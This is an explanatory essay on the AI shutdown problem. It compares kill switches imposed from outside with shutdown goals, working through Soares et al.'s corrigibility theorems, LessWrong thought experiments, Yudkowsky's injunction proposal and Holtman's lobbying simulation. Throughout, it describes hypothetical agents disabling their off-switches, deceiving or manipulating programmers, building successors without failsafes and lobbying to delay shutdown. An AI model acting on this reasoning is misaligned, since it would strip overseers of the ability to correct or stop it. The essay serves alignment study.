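# Why a shutdown switch imposed on an AI differs from a goal of shutting itself down

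## The two ways to make an AI stop

In AI safety research, the shutdown problem is how to build a capable AI system that people can still switch off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) divides it into three requirements. The system must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, it must not try to prevent or cause the press, and it must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Competence is required because some developers may choose a useful system over one that shuts down reliably if they can't have both.

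Builders can make an AI stop in two ways. They can attach something that stops the system regardless of its goals, such as a power switch, a shutdown routine in the software, or an operator with the authority to cut off the servers. Or they can make shutting down one of the system's goals. The two can look identical in ordinary use, because in both cases someone presses a button and the system shuts down. According to an old argument in alignment theory (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend), they differ once the system can interfere with its own switch. Almost any goal then gives the system a reason to remove an attached switch, while a goal of shutting down removes that reason or gives it a reason to keep the switch.

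Whether most machines shut down depends only on what people want. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that people could shut it down and could do nothing about it if it did. Thornley contrasts it with an imagined agent that knows about its off-switch and can act on that knowledge, for instance by disabling the switch, copying itself to new servers, making threats or blocking access to its power source. Whether that agent shuts down also depends on its own goals.

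### Agents, utilities and goals

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals. For example, a robot is an agent if it compares two corridors and takes the one that gets the coffee to your desk sooner. This definition doesn't require an inner life. Thornley points out that anyone who objects to saying a machine "wants" or "knows" something can read those words as "acts as if it wants" and "acts as if it knows".

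A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The coffee robot's might assign 10 to a delivered cup and 0 to no cup. Since agents are rarely certain what their actions will lead to, the standard way to compare actions is by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given the action. In symbols, $EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$, where $A$ is the action and $o$ runs over the outcomes.

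The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 4.4 and taking it guarantees only 4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice depends on the sizes of the values as well as their order, which will matter to anyone deciding how much an agent should value being off.

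A terminal goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a terminal one. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls terminal goals "final" and shows how little they need to resemble human goals with deliberately odd examples, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever. Money, computing power and, usually, staying switched on would be instrumental goals for an agent with either aim. Bostrom argues that an agent can place no final value on its own survival and still have a reason to survive, since it can do more for its goal later if it is still around. The abstract of *The Off-Switch Game*, a game-theoretic analysis of a robot with an off switch, likewise traces self-preservation to maximising expected utility, which requires no built-in instinct.

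The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up why an AI with a goal would avoid being shut down: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the longer passage this comes from, he expects machines to preserve themselves given "more or less" any definite objective. Conitzer (2026) quotes that passage in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* and stresses the "more or less". The thesis that very different terminal goals lead to the same few instrumental goals is called instrumental convergence, and a goal of being off is an obvious candidate for an exception.

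### Three places to put a shutdown rule

Suppose a company has built an agent whose terminal goal is to make paperclips, and wants a rule that makes the agent stop on command. The company could put this rule in one of three places.

The switch could be built into hardware or controlled by an operator. People usually picture this when they hear "kill switch", but it is too simple for current systems. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), reported that no red button exists. Companies can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many computers at once, so companies are experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources those agents need. These measures all belong to the first way to make an AI stop, because operators decide when to stop the system and the means of stopping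 it lie outside the program.

The rule could instead be code inside the machine that the goal does not mention. The company writes a function that suspends the agent to disk when someone presses a button, and leaves the rest of the program searching for ways to make paperclips. *Utility indifference*, an entry on the alignment theory reference site Arbital, explains that the program correctly models how the shutdown function will affect future paperclip production. If the program can also edit its own code, it has a reason to remove the function, because the version without it can be expected to make more paperclips. Arbital calls such code reflectively inconsistent, meaning that it would change itself if it could.

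The other way is to put the rule in the utility function, so that outcomes in which the agent has shut down score well, at least under some conditions. Arbital distinguishes including an off-switch in the agent from getting the agent "to want to shut down if the off-switch is pressed". An agent that wanted this would keep its shutdown code, and we would expect it to write some if it found none.

The power switch and the shutdown code that the agent's utility function doesn't mention are both *external inhibitions*. The utility function gives no value to either, so each matters to the agent only through its effect on paperclips. "External" here means outside what the agent maximises, so a routine in the agent's own source code can be as external as a hardware switch. A contributor to a 2011 forum debate, *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, drew the same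 boundary when warning against relying on "something outside the optimization process".

Conversely, a button on the wall can be part of a shutdown goal if the agent's utility function refers to it. To classify a mechanism, you need to know what role, if any, it has in the agent's goals, not where it is.

A penalty for blocking the button fits neither description neatly. Builders could add one and leave the paperclip goal alone. The penalty would be part of the utility function, but the agent would still gain nothing from being off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), which set out the shutdown problem in its usual form, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues consider penalties for blocking the button and for deceiving or manipulating the programmers. They find the approach generally unsatisfactory because an agent penalised for deception, for example, would have an incentive to look for ways of misleading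 people that the definition of "deception" misses. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

### Wanting to be off, and wanting to be off when told

"A goal of shutting down" can mean two quite different things, and discussions often slide between them.

An agent with an *unconditional* shutdown goal wants to be off under all circumstances. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building agents with this as their only final goal. Such an agent will press its own off-button if it can. To get work from it, the builders have to block its access, for example by locking the button in a safe and offering access in exchange for completed tasks. Conitzer's variant makes shutdown the primary goal and adds a secondary objective for the agent to pursue if it fails to shut itself down.

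An agent with a *conditional* shutdown goal wants to be off if someone has pressed the button, and otherwise wants something else. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* has convenient names for the two halves, an "on-goal" and an "off-goal", with the button deciding which applies. Soares and colleagues write it as a utility function in two pieces:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if the button stays unpressed} \\ U_S & \text{if someone presses it} \end{cases}$$

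$U_N$ is the normal goal, such as making paperclips. In the simplest version, $U_S$ gives a high number to shutting down after a button press and a low number to anything else.

The formula determines what the agent wants after its button is pressed, but not whether it wants the press to happen. That depends on how the utility available after a press compares with the utility available without one, so the sizes of the numbers matter, as they did in the umbrella example. Thornley distinguishes three things an agent might do about its button: leave it alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. An agent with an unconditional goal and a working button tries to cause the press. Knowing that an agent's goal is conditional isn't enough to predict which of the three it will do.

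Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone, as part of a broader property they call corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it preserves all these traits in any successor it builds, including a rewritten version of itself. An agent that is always trying to get its button pressed is not corrigible, even though it is very willing to be turned off.

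Both goals need a definition of "off". Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining it as computing use below a threshold. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, divides the problem into defining "off" and switching between goals. He wants an agent that suspends itself safely to disk without first building a hidden copy to pursue its old goal or taking over everything in reach to make sure it stays off. Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, worries that a machine told to turn itself off could do so but leave many helpers still working on the original task. He thinks careful specification can deal with most of this. Operators with an external switch face a similar difficulty, since they too must know which servers, copies and helpers to turn off.

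### What a system can do and what it wants

These distinctions fit within a broader one from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which divides methods for controlling an advanced AI into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the main forms of capability control. Boxing restricts the system's contact with the world, and stunting limits its abilities or information. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Tripwires are hidden tests that trigger a shutdown when the system crosses a set limit. Motivation selection includes specifying the system's goals directly, according to the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method*.

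An external inhibition is a form of capability control. The clearest case is a tripwire, which is in effect a shutdown switch triggered by a sensor instead of an operator. A commentary on the chapter, published by the IEET, sorts tripwires by what triggers them: an attempt to breach containment, a new or fast-growing ability, or a suspicious change in the system's internal processing. A shutdown goal, conditional or not, is a form of motivation selection.

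Capability control and motivation selection are not fully separate. The IEET commentary notes that incentive methods seem to overlap with motivation selection, since they work only on a system that wants what they offer. Conitzer deliberately combines the two approaches, using walls to contain the agent and giving it a reason to press a shutdown button. The agent sits inside two nested sandboxes, with the button between the inner and outer walls, so any ability strong enough to break the inner wall also gives it access to the button. He describes this as a tripwire that the AI itself wants to succeed.

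### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms in place, the argument against external inhibitions can be stated as four premises and a conclusion.

1. The agent has a goal, and chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. Being off would serve the goal worse than staying on.
3. The agent knows that the switch exists and what it does.
4. The agent can affect whether the switch works or whether anyone uses it, at a cost smaller than the loss it expects from leaving the switch alone.
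5. So the agent has a reason to remove the switch.

Soares and colleagues list several ways an AI could remove a shutdown switch or make it ineffective: disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, manipulating the programmers into not pressing it, and building new agents that have no button.

A numerical example illustrates the cost clause in premise 4. The coffee robot values a delivered cup at 10 and no cup at 0. If it expects a one-in-ten chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and expects to succeed otherwise, leaving the switch alone is worth 9 to it. Disabling the switch is worth 10 minus any value lost in doing so, so any method that loses less than 1 is better. This shows only that the agent has *a* reason to disable the switch, and other reasons may outweigh it. Bostrom likewise writes that such agents would care about their survival "instrumentally to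 some degree".

The two ways to stop an AI target different premises in the list. Capability control leaves the agent's goal unchanged and tries to make premise 3 or 4 false, by keeping the agent ignorant of the switch or by making the switch too hard for it to reach. MuZero is safe to switch off because both premises are false of it. A shutdown goal changes premise 2 and leaves premises 3 and 4 as they are.

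Being off serves an unconditional shutdown goal better than anything else, so the same reasoning that led the coffee robot to disable its switch leads an agent with this goal to use its switch. A conditional shutdown goal changes the reasoning less. After the button is pressed, premise 2 is false, and the agent has no reason to resist or to remove its shutdown code. Before a press, whether premise 2 holds depends on which future has higher utility for the agent, the one where the button is pressed or the one where it isn't.

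## Thought experiments about rules an agent does not value

In March 2011, a member of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, asked for the standard rebuttal to the popular idea that builders can make a superintelligent machine safe by programming it with failsafe rules like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The replies to *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* gave one, mostly through short hypothetical examples. Such a rule is part of the agent's code, but it inhibits the agent from outside its goals.

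### Ten thousand paperclips a day

One reply described a hypothetical paperclip maximiser with a built-in rule to make only 10,000 paperclips a day. The agent still wants as many paperclips as possible, so it looks for a way past the rule. In the reply's four examples, the agent could delete the rule, build other paperclip makers that don't have it, make giant paperclips that later break up into millions of small ones, or attach a motor to the Earth and spin it until a day lasts a fraction of a second. With one-second days, the rule would allow 864 million paperclips every 24 hours.

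The list mixes two problems. Deleting the rule and building paperclip makers without it both leave the rule with no effect. Making giant paperclips and spinning the Earth faster to shorten the days both obey the rule exactly as written. The Earth example is not a forecast, since the planet would fly apart long before it spun that fast.

Builders could try to close the loopholes one at a time, but they would have to anticipate every loophole and every way around each fix. The reply concluded that it is better to build an AI that doesn't want to break the rule. Muehlhauser and Helm made much the same argument a year later in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They expect a very capable machine to treat rules "outside of" its goals as obstacles, and either to delete the code containing them or to create new machines without it.

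Another forum member proposed tying the rule to an outside authority by having every AI check each action against a single, constantly updated database of law. Someone replied that a paperclip maximiser would then prioritise influencing the courts and legislatures, or simply controlling what is written into law. A rule to stop on an operator's command has the same weakness, because the agent can influence the operator. An agent could scheme this way just because doing so efficiently served its goal, though the proposer thought such scheming sounded like a human vice or malicious programming.

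### Taxpayers and thieves

One forum member asked how a rule differs from what the agent wants, and two others answered with stories about people.

The first story has two businessmen in a country that takes half of everyone's earnings in tax. One wants only to make money, so he sets up legal shelters abroad, which let him meet the requirement to pay his taxes while paying very little. The other loves paying taxes because it helps his country, so he doesn't bother with shelters. If each owes 50,000 and a shelter would save 40,000 for 5,000 in fees, the first man is 35,000 better off using one. The second could gain the same amount, but he would lose something he values more. If no shelters existed, both men would pay in full and the tax office could not tell them apart.

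The other story compares a kleptomaniac, who respects property rights but steals compulsively, with a professional thief, who steals because he values stealing. Only the kleptomaniac has a reason to try therapy, medication or a change of surroundings. Similarly, smokers who want to quit are less likely to keep smoking than smokers who don't, even if their cravings are equally strong. An agent with a shutdown routine that it doesn't value resembles the kleptomaniac. It will shut down if someone presses the button today, but until someone does, it has a reason to look for a way to get rid of the routine.

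The writer who proposed the kleptomaniac thought experiment admitted that reasoning from people to machines is tricky, but thought this analogy was sound. People have found ways around many of their own built-in compulsions, so on this view an AI a thousand times smarter and optimised for self-modification would get past its rules almost at once.

### Targets and constraints

The member who had asked about rules and wants found all this anthropomorphic, so the person who devised the kleptomaniac example restated the point in terms of an optimising system. A target is what the system works towards, and it determines which plans the system explores. A constraint limits which of those plans the system can choose. The system discards any plan that misses its target, because that is what optimising for a target means. It has no such reason to discard a plan that gets round a constraint, and it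 chooses that plan if it comes closer to the target than the others do.

Elsewhere in the 2011 thread, someone gave a pair of paperclip makers that makes this exact. The first gets one unit of utility for each paperclip that exists, and a separate rule permits it to make ten a day. The second gets one unit for each paperclip it makes, up to a maximum of ten a day. If $n$ is the number made in a day, then roughly

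$$U_1(n) = n \ \text{ with a separate rule that } n \le 10, \qquad U_2(n) = \min(n, 10).$$

Suppose the first agent could make 1,000 paperclips a day without the rule. Obeying is worth 10 to it and disabling the rule is worth 1,000 minus the effort, so it has a strong reason to disable the rule. The second agent has no separate rule to disable, and it values 1,000 paperclips no more than 10.

The argument does not cover a constraint that works as a filter, screening all plans before the agent compares them. Such a filter could reject the plan "disable the filter", and the agent would then never choose that plan, however many paperclips it would produce. One forum member suggested something like this, a module that forbids certain options as instrumental goals.

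Such a filter blocks only the plans it recognises. If it stops the agent from writing an unrestricted copy of itself, the agent could instead assemble a network of processors that happens to behave like one. The builders could forbid that too, and the agent could look for another way. The constraint therefore holds only while the filter covers every plan the agent can find, and the builders have to anticipate those plans even though they built the agent to be better than them at solving problems.

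### Stopping after ten seconds

The sceptic had a better objection than anthropomorphism. A program is a set of instructions, and nothing in the machine marks one as a desire and another as a constraint. The sceptic asked why an agent told to "optimise X for ten seconds" would care about "optimise X" but treat "for ten seconds" as an obstacle. The sceptic argued that limits on time and energy are design specifications, like the definition of a paperclip, and that the agent needs all of them to measure how well it is doing. An agent computing as many digits of pi as possible within a fixed limit on time and energy would gain nothing by exceeding it, because the extra digits wouldn't count towards its goal.

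A sceptic suggested that the roles might be reversed, with "maximise paperclips" as the constraint and "try not to murder everyone" as what the agent cares about. They also found it hard to believe that anyone sophisticated enough to build a self-improving AI would fail so badly at setting its limits.

The reply granted most of this. If "X for ten seconds" is the target, the system looks for plans that do X for ten seconds and has no reason to override the limit. Nobody in the exchange had shown that such a target is hard to write. The claim was only that a limit is safer in the target than in a failsafe when the system is sufficiently capable.

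The two sides found that they agreed but had been using "failsafe" differently. The sceptic meant a limit that is part of the agent's goal, while the others meant a limit outside it. An agent avoids exceeding a limit if doing so lowers its plan's score. But if exceeding the limit only triggers a separate routine that halts the agent, the agent has a reason to disable that routine.

In the ten-second example, the goal of doing something for ten seconds doesn't require the agent to stop then. According to the thread, an agent that does something for twenty seconds has also done it for ten, "in the same sense that all months have 28 days". Suppose the utility function counts only the digits of pi computed in the first ten seconds. After that, the agent gains nothing from running or from being off, so it has no reason to resist being switched off or to switch itself off. During the first ten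 seconds, however, it has a reason to seize every computer within reach. Capping what an agent can gain therefore doesn't give it a goal of stopping, and builders who want it to stop have to include stopping in the target.

### Limits met to the letter

Moving the paperclip limit into the target removes the agent's reason for two of the four original tricks, deleting the limit and building makers without it. The other two, giant paperclips and short days, may still work because they exploit the words "paperclip" and "day", which are now part of the target.

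Much of the forum discussion concerned limits of this sort. If the builders define a paperclip by its shape, the agent might make atom-sized ones, which the office-supply company that built it would not want. If they add a rule against murder, it might encase people in carbonite, which keeps them alive but out of its way. Valuing the rule would not prevent this, since encasing someone in carbonite isn't murder. Another member had once suggested limiting the risk by building an AI that cared only about a small geographical area. The reply was that it would consume the rest of the universe to improve that area. Even the agent with a maximum of ten paperclips a day might wipe out all life to protect its future production.

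A limit creates a subtler problem when the agent wants to get as close to it as possible, because the agent may use all its resources to check how close it is. Builders could limit the checking too, but the agent would then have to check that limit, and so on, in what one member called an "infinite tower of limits".

These difficulties led Muehlhauser and Helm to conclude that rules "within" an AI's goals would work no better than rules outside them. Their example is "do not harm humans", which depends on what counts as harm and who counts as human, and which gives no guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. They are right that this rule is hard to word, but that doesn't make the two kinds of rule equally bad in every case. An agent has a reason to remove a rule outside its goals however well it is written, whereas better wording can in principle fix a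 rule within them.

A goal of shutting down also requires much less than a goal of never harming anyone, but it is still not trivial to word. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that receives the shutdown signal while constructing a building. If it lets go of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first has to dismantle what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

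### Why a successor may lack the rule

An AI can lose a failsafe without attacking it, for example when it designs its own replacement. It will try to give the replacement its own goal, because a replacement that shares the goal will do more to achieve it. It has no such reason to copy a rule that has no value under that goal, and it has a reason to leave the rule out if the rule interferes with the goal. Some failsafes might carry over because the AI reuses its old code, but a forum member doubted that they would last through many rounds of rewriting. If each rewrite had a 90% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would have about a one-in-eight chance of surviving twenty rewrites.

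The argument doesn't depend on self-improvement, because any agent that can write software can write some that ignores the rule. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to write control software for the heavy machinery on a construction project. It could design the machines to halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this would take slightly more time or computing power. They show that even an agent carefully designed to be indifferent to its button would not include this feature if it took any extra time or computing power. An agent with a plain failsafe and an ordinary goal has no more reason to include it.

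A system might also lose its original goal while building a more capable successor, as one participant in the 2011 debate pointed out. Making shutdown part of the goal gives the agent a reason to pass it on, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will do so competently.

### Building something that looks for a way round you

Soares and colleagues argue against relying on a rule that is meant to be too strong for the agent to get past, even if the builders expect it to work. Their example is an agent with penalties for deceiving its programmers, but the reasoning applies to any barrier that leaves the agent with a motive to get past it.

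An agent with a reason to get around its programmers will search for ways to do it, generating possible ways of misleading or obstructing people and computing which would succeed. Even if the builders are confident that it will find nothing, they have written a program that will harm them if the search succeeds, when they could have written one that never runs the search. Similarly, if a toaster's heating coil runs too hot, adding a refrigerating element leaves the coil as hot as before, so it makes more sense to fix the coil.

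This is advice about design, and it doesn't show that such searches usually succeed. Someone who can't remove the motive may still prefer a barrier to nothing, since even an imperfect failsafe can lower the risk. The argument is strongest when the agent is more capable than the people judging the barrier, because it may see weaknesses they miss.

### A shutdown that the agent cannot reconsider

Three years before the forum debate, Yudkowsky described a case in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) that fits neither side of the distinction. The programmers of a self-modifying AI are still loading and testing its goals. A mistake at this stage could give it a goal nobody intended, such as filling the universe with tiny smiley faces. It might then realise that hiding its thoughts from the programmers would help it achieve that goal. An AI that has decided to deceive its programmers has therefore probably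 gone wrong, and the programmers know this.

Yudkowsky proposes an AI whose goal system represents the fact that it is incomplete and that people outside are still programming it. The AI would also care about those people. It could adopt a rule that if it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right, it shuts down in a controlled way instead. It would keep this rule while revising its own code because, by its present goals, a later decision to deceive is evidence of a malfunction. It also expects that a malfunctioning version of itself would decide against shutting down if it could weigh the choice, so the shutdown has to happen automatically.

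An example with invented numbers shows why the two versions disagree. Suppose the present AI believes that 99 out of 100 decisions to deceive would come from a malfunction. By its present goals, leaving a malfunction running is a loss of 1,000 and an unnecessary shutdown is a loss of 50. If such a decision ever comes up, the AI expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 without the rule and 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 with it. It therefore prefers to have the rule, for much the same reason that people hand over their car keys before a party. The later version has different values. By those values, the choice is between a universe of smiley faces and nothing, so it would cancel the shutdown if it could.

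The argument against external inhibitions assumes that being off would serve the agent's goal worse than staying on. This is false for the present AI in the one situation where the rule applies, so it has no reason to remove the rule, although it would have one if the rule were a plain external inhibition. The assumption is true for the malfunctioning version, so the rule then works like a switch on the wall and must take effect before that version can interfere with it.

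The AI does not value shutdown for its own sake and has no reason to trigger the rule. Yudkowsky expects a finished AI to recognise that it is finished and discard any injunction that depends on its programmers being in a superior position.

One reader asked what would stop the AI from reconsidering before the shutdown triggered. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with the right structure to write such a rule would also check its code for race conditions, timing faults that would let the faulty reasoning act before the shutdown. He thought the rule was pointless without that check. He conceded that shutting down isn't always safe, but thought it safer than running an AI whose moral system had gone wrong.

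Another reader wondered how the rule could survive self-modification unless it protected itself. Yudkowsky didn't want the rule to protect itself, because a rule that forbade its own reconsideration could just as easily lock in a mistake. He thought it should last only as long as the AI's ordinary reasoning supports it.

A reader suggested that the injunction amounted to a second, simpler AI guarding the main one, and that the main one could outwit it. Yudkowsky replied that the injunction is not a second AI. The proposal relies on the error being simpler to describe than the system that makes it. It also assumes direct access to the way the AI represents its decisions. With that access, a simple check could recognise an intention to deceive, or a plan to bypass the rule, even if the AI's outward behaviour looked harmless. Suspending the AI to disk then takes no judgement. He was less sure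 about an AI that decides, while rewriting itself, not to reproduce the rule. That decision might also trigger the shutdown, but it leads to a recursion he did not yet know how to handle.

A more serious worry is that an AI that knows which thoughts will shut it down can plan to avoid having them. If it notices that a course of action might lead to a forbidden thought, it can choose another. Often this is good behaviour, but sometimes the AI will be using a loophole that the programmers would have hated and that exists because they wrote the tests without a finished AI to help them.

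This brings back the search that Soares and colleagues warn against, in a design meant to avoid it. The damage depends on what has gone wrong. An AI that still cares what its programmers intend has a reason to tell them about a gap in the tests. Once a malfunction has removed that concern, the injunction works as an external inhibition, though its sensor is unusually well placed.

In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky says he has not worked out the mathematics, calls the scheme "only a dream" for now, and warns that an ad-hoc patch would not do.

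### How far invented cases can go

Thought experiments like these can show how an agent gets a reason to evade a rule, and why that reason goes away when following the rule becomes part of the agent's goal.

These thought experiments can't show how strong an agent's reason to escape a rule is, because whoever writes them chooses the numbers. If the tax shelter cost 45,000 in fees instead of 5,000, the unwilling businessman would pay his taxes, as the patriot does. Many smokers want to quit, know about the available treatments, and still smoke for years. The prediction that an AI would escape its rules almost at once comes from the assumption that it is a thousand times smarter than a person, and the kleptomaniac example doesn't support that assumption.

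The thought experiments also cannot show how many systems would have such a reason. One participant in the LessWrong thread accepted the argument only for "a particular kind of utility-maximizer and a particular kind of safeguard". Muehlhauser and Helm similarly limit their version to a future AI whose utility function assigns values to states of the world, setting aside the reinforcement-learning agents of their day, whose only goal was to maximise expected reward.

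## Calculating when an agent disables, presses or ignores its button

The stories about taxpayers and paperclip makers don't show how strong an agent's reason to remove its switch is. With a short calculation, we can vary the numbers and see where the agent's choice changes. We can also place external inhibitions and shutdown goals on a single scale of how much utility the agent gets from being off.

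### Three options and two thresholds

Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it runs to the end of its task and $s$ units if it shuts down before then. If it does nothing about its button, it expects someone to press it with probability 0.4. It could instead disable the button, or make sure that someone presses it, and either would cost it $c$ units. Its three options are worth:

$$\begin{aligned}
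\text{leave the button alone} &= 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4s = 6 + 0.4s\\
\text{disable it} &= 10 - c\\
\text{cause a press} &= s - c
\end{aligned}$$

Disabling the button beats leaving it alone when $10 - c > 6 + 0.4s$. Rearranging gives $0.4s < 4 - c$, so the agent disables the button when

$$s < 10 - 2.5c.$$

Causing a press beats leaving the button alone when $s - c > 6 + 0.4s$, which means $0.6s > 6 + c$, or

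$$s > 10 + \frac{c}{0.6}.$$

Between these thresholds the agent leaves the button alone. If interfering costs 1, the thresholds are 7.5 and about 11.7:

| Value of being off ($s$) | Leave alone | Disable | Cause a press | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | −1 | disable |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 4 | disable |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | leave alone |
| 12 | 10.8 | 9 | 11 | cause a press |
| 100 | 46 | 9 | 99 | cause a press |

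An external inhibition is the case $s = 0$, because the agent gets nothing from being off. Leaving the button in place is worth 6 to it and running without the button is worth 10, so it will give up anything under 4 to disable it. An agent with a strong shutdown goal might have $s = 100$. Leaving the button alone is then worth 46, and the agent will give up anything under 54 to get it pressed. Disabling the button would leave it with at most 10, so it has no reason to do that.

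More capable agents can usually interfere with less effort, which makes $c$ smaller. The range in which the agent leaves its button alone is about $4.2c$ wide. If $c$ is 5, the range runs from −2.5 to 18.3, so the agent tolerates even a switch it doesn't value. If $c$ is 0.1, the range runs from 9.75 to about 10.17. If $c$ is 0, the range shrinks to the single point $s = 10$, where all three options are worth the same.

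If the chance of a press is $p$, the thresholds become $10 - c/p$ and $10 + c/(1-p)$. An agent that expects a press only one time in a hundred will give up less than 0.1 to remove a switch it doesn't value, so operators who rarely use their switch give the agent little reason to disable it. But an agent planning something its operators would want to stop will expect a press with high probability, which gives it more reason to disable the switch.

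Thornley proved a more general result, which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. If an agent cares only about the consequences of interfering with the button, not about interfering itself, it reliably prevents a press when it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably causes one when it prefers what it expects after a press. This matches the worked example with $c = 0$.

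### A factory that lobbies

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this kind of choice with an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten cars, or build nine and use the spare capacity to lobby the public. It earns 1 for each electric car and 2 for each petrol car until people press a "stop petrol car production" button, after which it loses 2 for each petrol car. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button at the end of step 6. The button changes what the factory should make rather than turning the agent off, but the incentives are the same.

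The agent switched to electric cars after the button was pressed, but beforehand it lobbied to delay the press whenever lobbying had any effect. Holtman then varied the reward for an electric car built after the press, which corresponds to $s$. At 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 the agent lobbied to delay the press, and at 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 it lobbied to bring it forward. Of the seven values he tried, the agent stopped lobbying only at 2.0, which was also the reward for a petrol car before the press. An agent's obedience after a press is therefore weak evidence of what it will do beforehand.

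### The 2015 model

Soares and colleagues had already proved general versions of the two thresholds, using a model with three time steps. The agent first chooses an action $a_1$. The programmers then either press the button or don't, and the agent observes which. The agent then chooses a second action $a_2$, which may be to shut down. The agent assigns a probability to a press after each possible first action, so it can predict what it would do after each observation and pick the first action with the highest expected utility.

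The programmers start with the normal goal $U_N$, which is their first attempt at writing down what they want and may contain mistakes, and the shutdown goal $U_S$. Their task is to combine the two into a utility function $U$ that meets five requirements:

1. $U$ gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. $U$ gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. $U$ gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
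4. $U$ gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

The obvious combination is the conditional shutdown goal described earlier, where shutting down after a press has value $s$. It meets the first requirement if staying on after a press is worth less than $s$. Theorems 1 and 2 show how it can fail the second and third.

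Theorem 1 compares a default action $a^*$ with an action $a^-$ that serves the normal goal slightly worse but makes a press less likely, such as deceiving the programmers. Write $v_N(a)$ for the value of an action under $U_N$ if nobody presses the button. If

$$v_N(a^*) > v_N(a^-) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{press}; a^*) > P(\text{press}; a^-),$$

then there is a threshold $\zeta$ such that the agent prefers $a^-$ whenever $s < \zeta$. The proof gives a value for it:

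$$\zeta = v_N(a^-) - \frac{\chi}{\delta}\,P(\text{no press}; a^*),$$

where $\chi$ is what the interference costs and $\delta$ is how much it raises the chance of no press. In the worked example, $v_N(a^-)$ is $10 - c$, $\chi$ is $c$, $\delta$ is 0.4 and the chance of no press is 0.6. The formula gives $10 - c - 1.5c$, which is the same $10 - 2.5c$ as before.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which an action $a^+$ serves the normal goal slightly worse but makes a press more likely. The agent prefers $a^+$ once $s$ exceeds some threshold. It causes a press more readily in this model than in the worked example, because the model counts the loss from interfering only if nobody presses the button. An agent that can guarantee a press never incurs this loss, so it causes one as soon as $s$ exceeds 10.

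An agent above this threshold that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose to get the programmers to press it. Setting $s$ very high as a precaution can therefore make an agent dangerous in a new way, though defenders of shutdown-seeking agents consider this danger manageable.

The conditions in the theorems don't define manipulation, because unobjectionable actions can also meet them. For example, an agent that takes extra care to make a new subagent stoppable might reassure its programmers and so make them less likely to press the button. This fits the description of $a^-$, although nobody would object to it. Theorem 1 only requires that at least one objectionable action fits.

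For this simple version, Soares and colleagues suggest setting $s$ to the most utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, which is 10 in the worked example. They add that a value close to this may be good enough while manipulation would lose the agent a lot of utility, but that it has to become more exact as that loss shrinks.

### Paying the agent for a press

A fixed value of $s$ won't keep the agent indifferent to the button for long. Suppose the builders set $s$ to 10, and the agent then wins a lottery that raises the value of finishing its task from 10 to 50. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34, so the agent will give up any amount of value under 16 to disable it. If a setback instead lowers the value of finishing to 2, leaving the button alone is worth 5.2, and the agent will give up any amount under 4.8 to get it pressed.

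*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the difficulty in terms of preferences. We want an agent that will give up resources to turn a poor result into a good one, but not to swap either result for a shutdown, or a shutdown for either result. A standard maximiser gives every outcome one number. If it won't give up any resources, however few, to make these swaps in either direction, a shutdown must have the same number as both the poor result and the good one. The two results must then have the same number as each other, so the agent wouldn't give up resources to turn the poor one into the good one.

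Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapt from their co-author Stuart Armstrong, replaces the fixed number with one that changes with the agent's expectations:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

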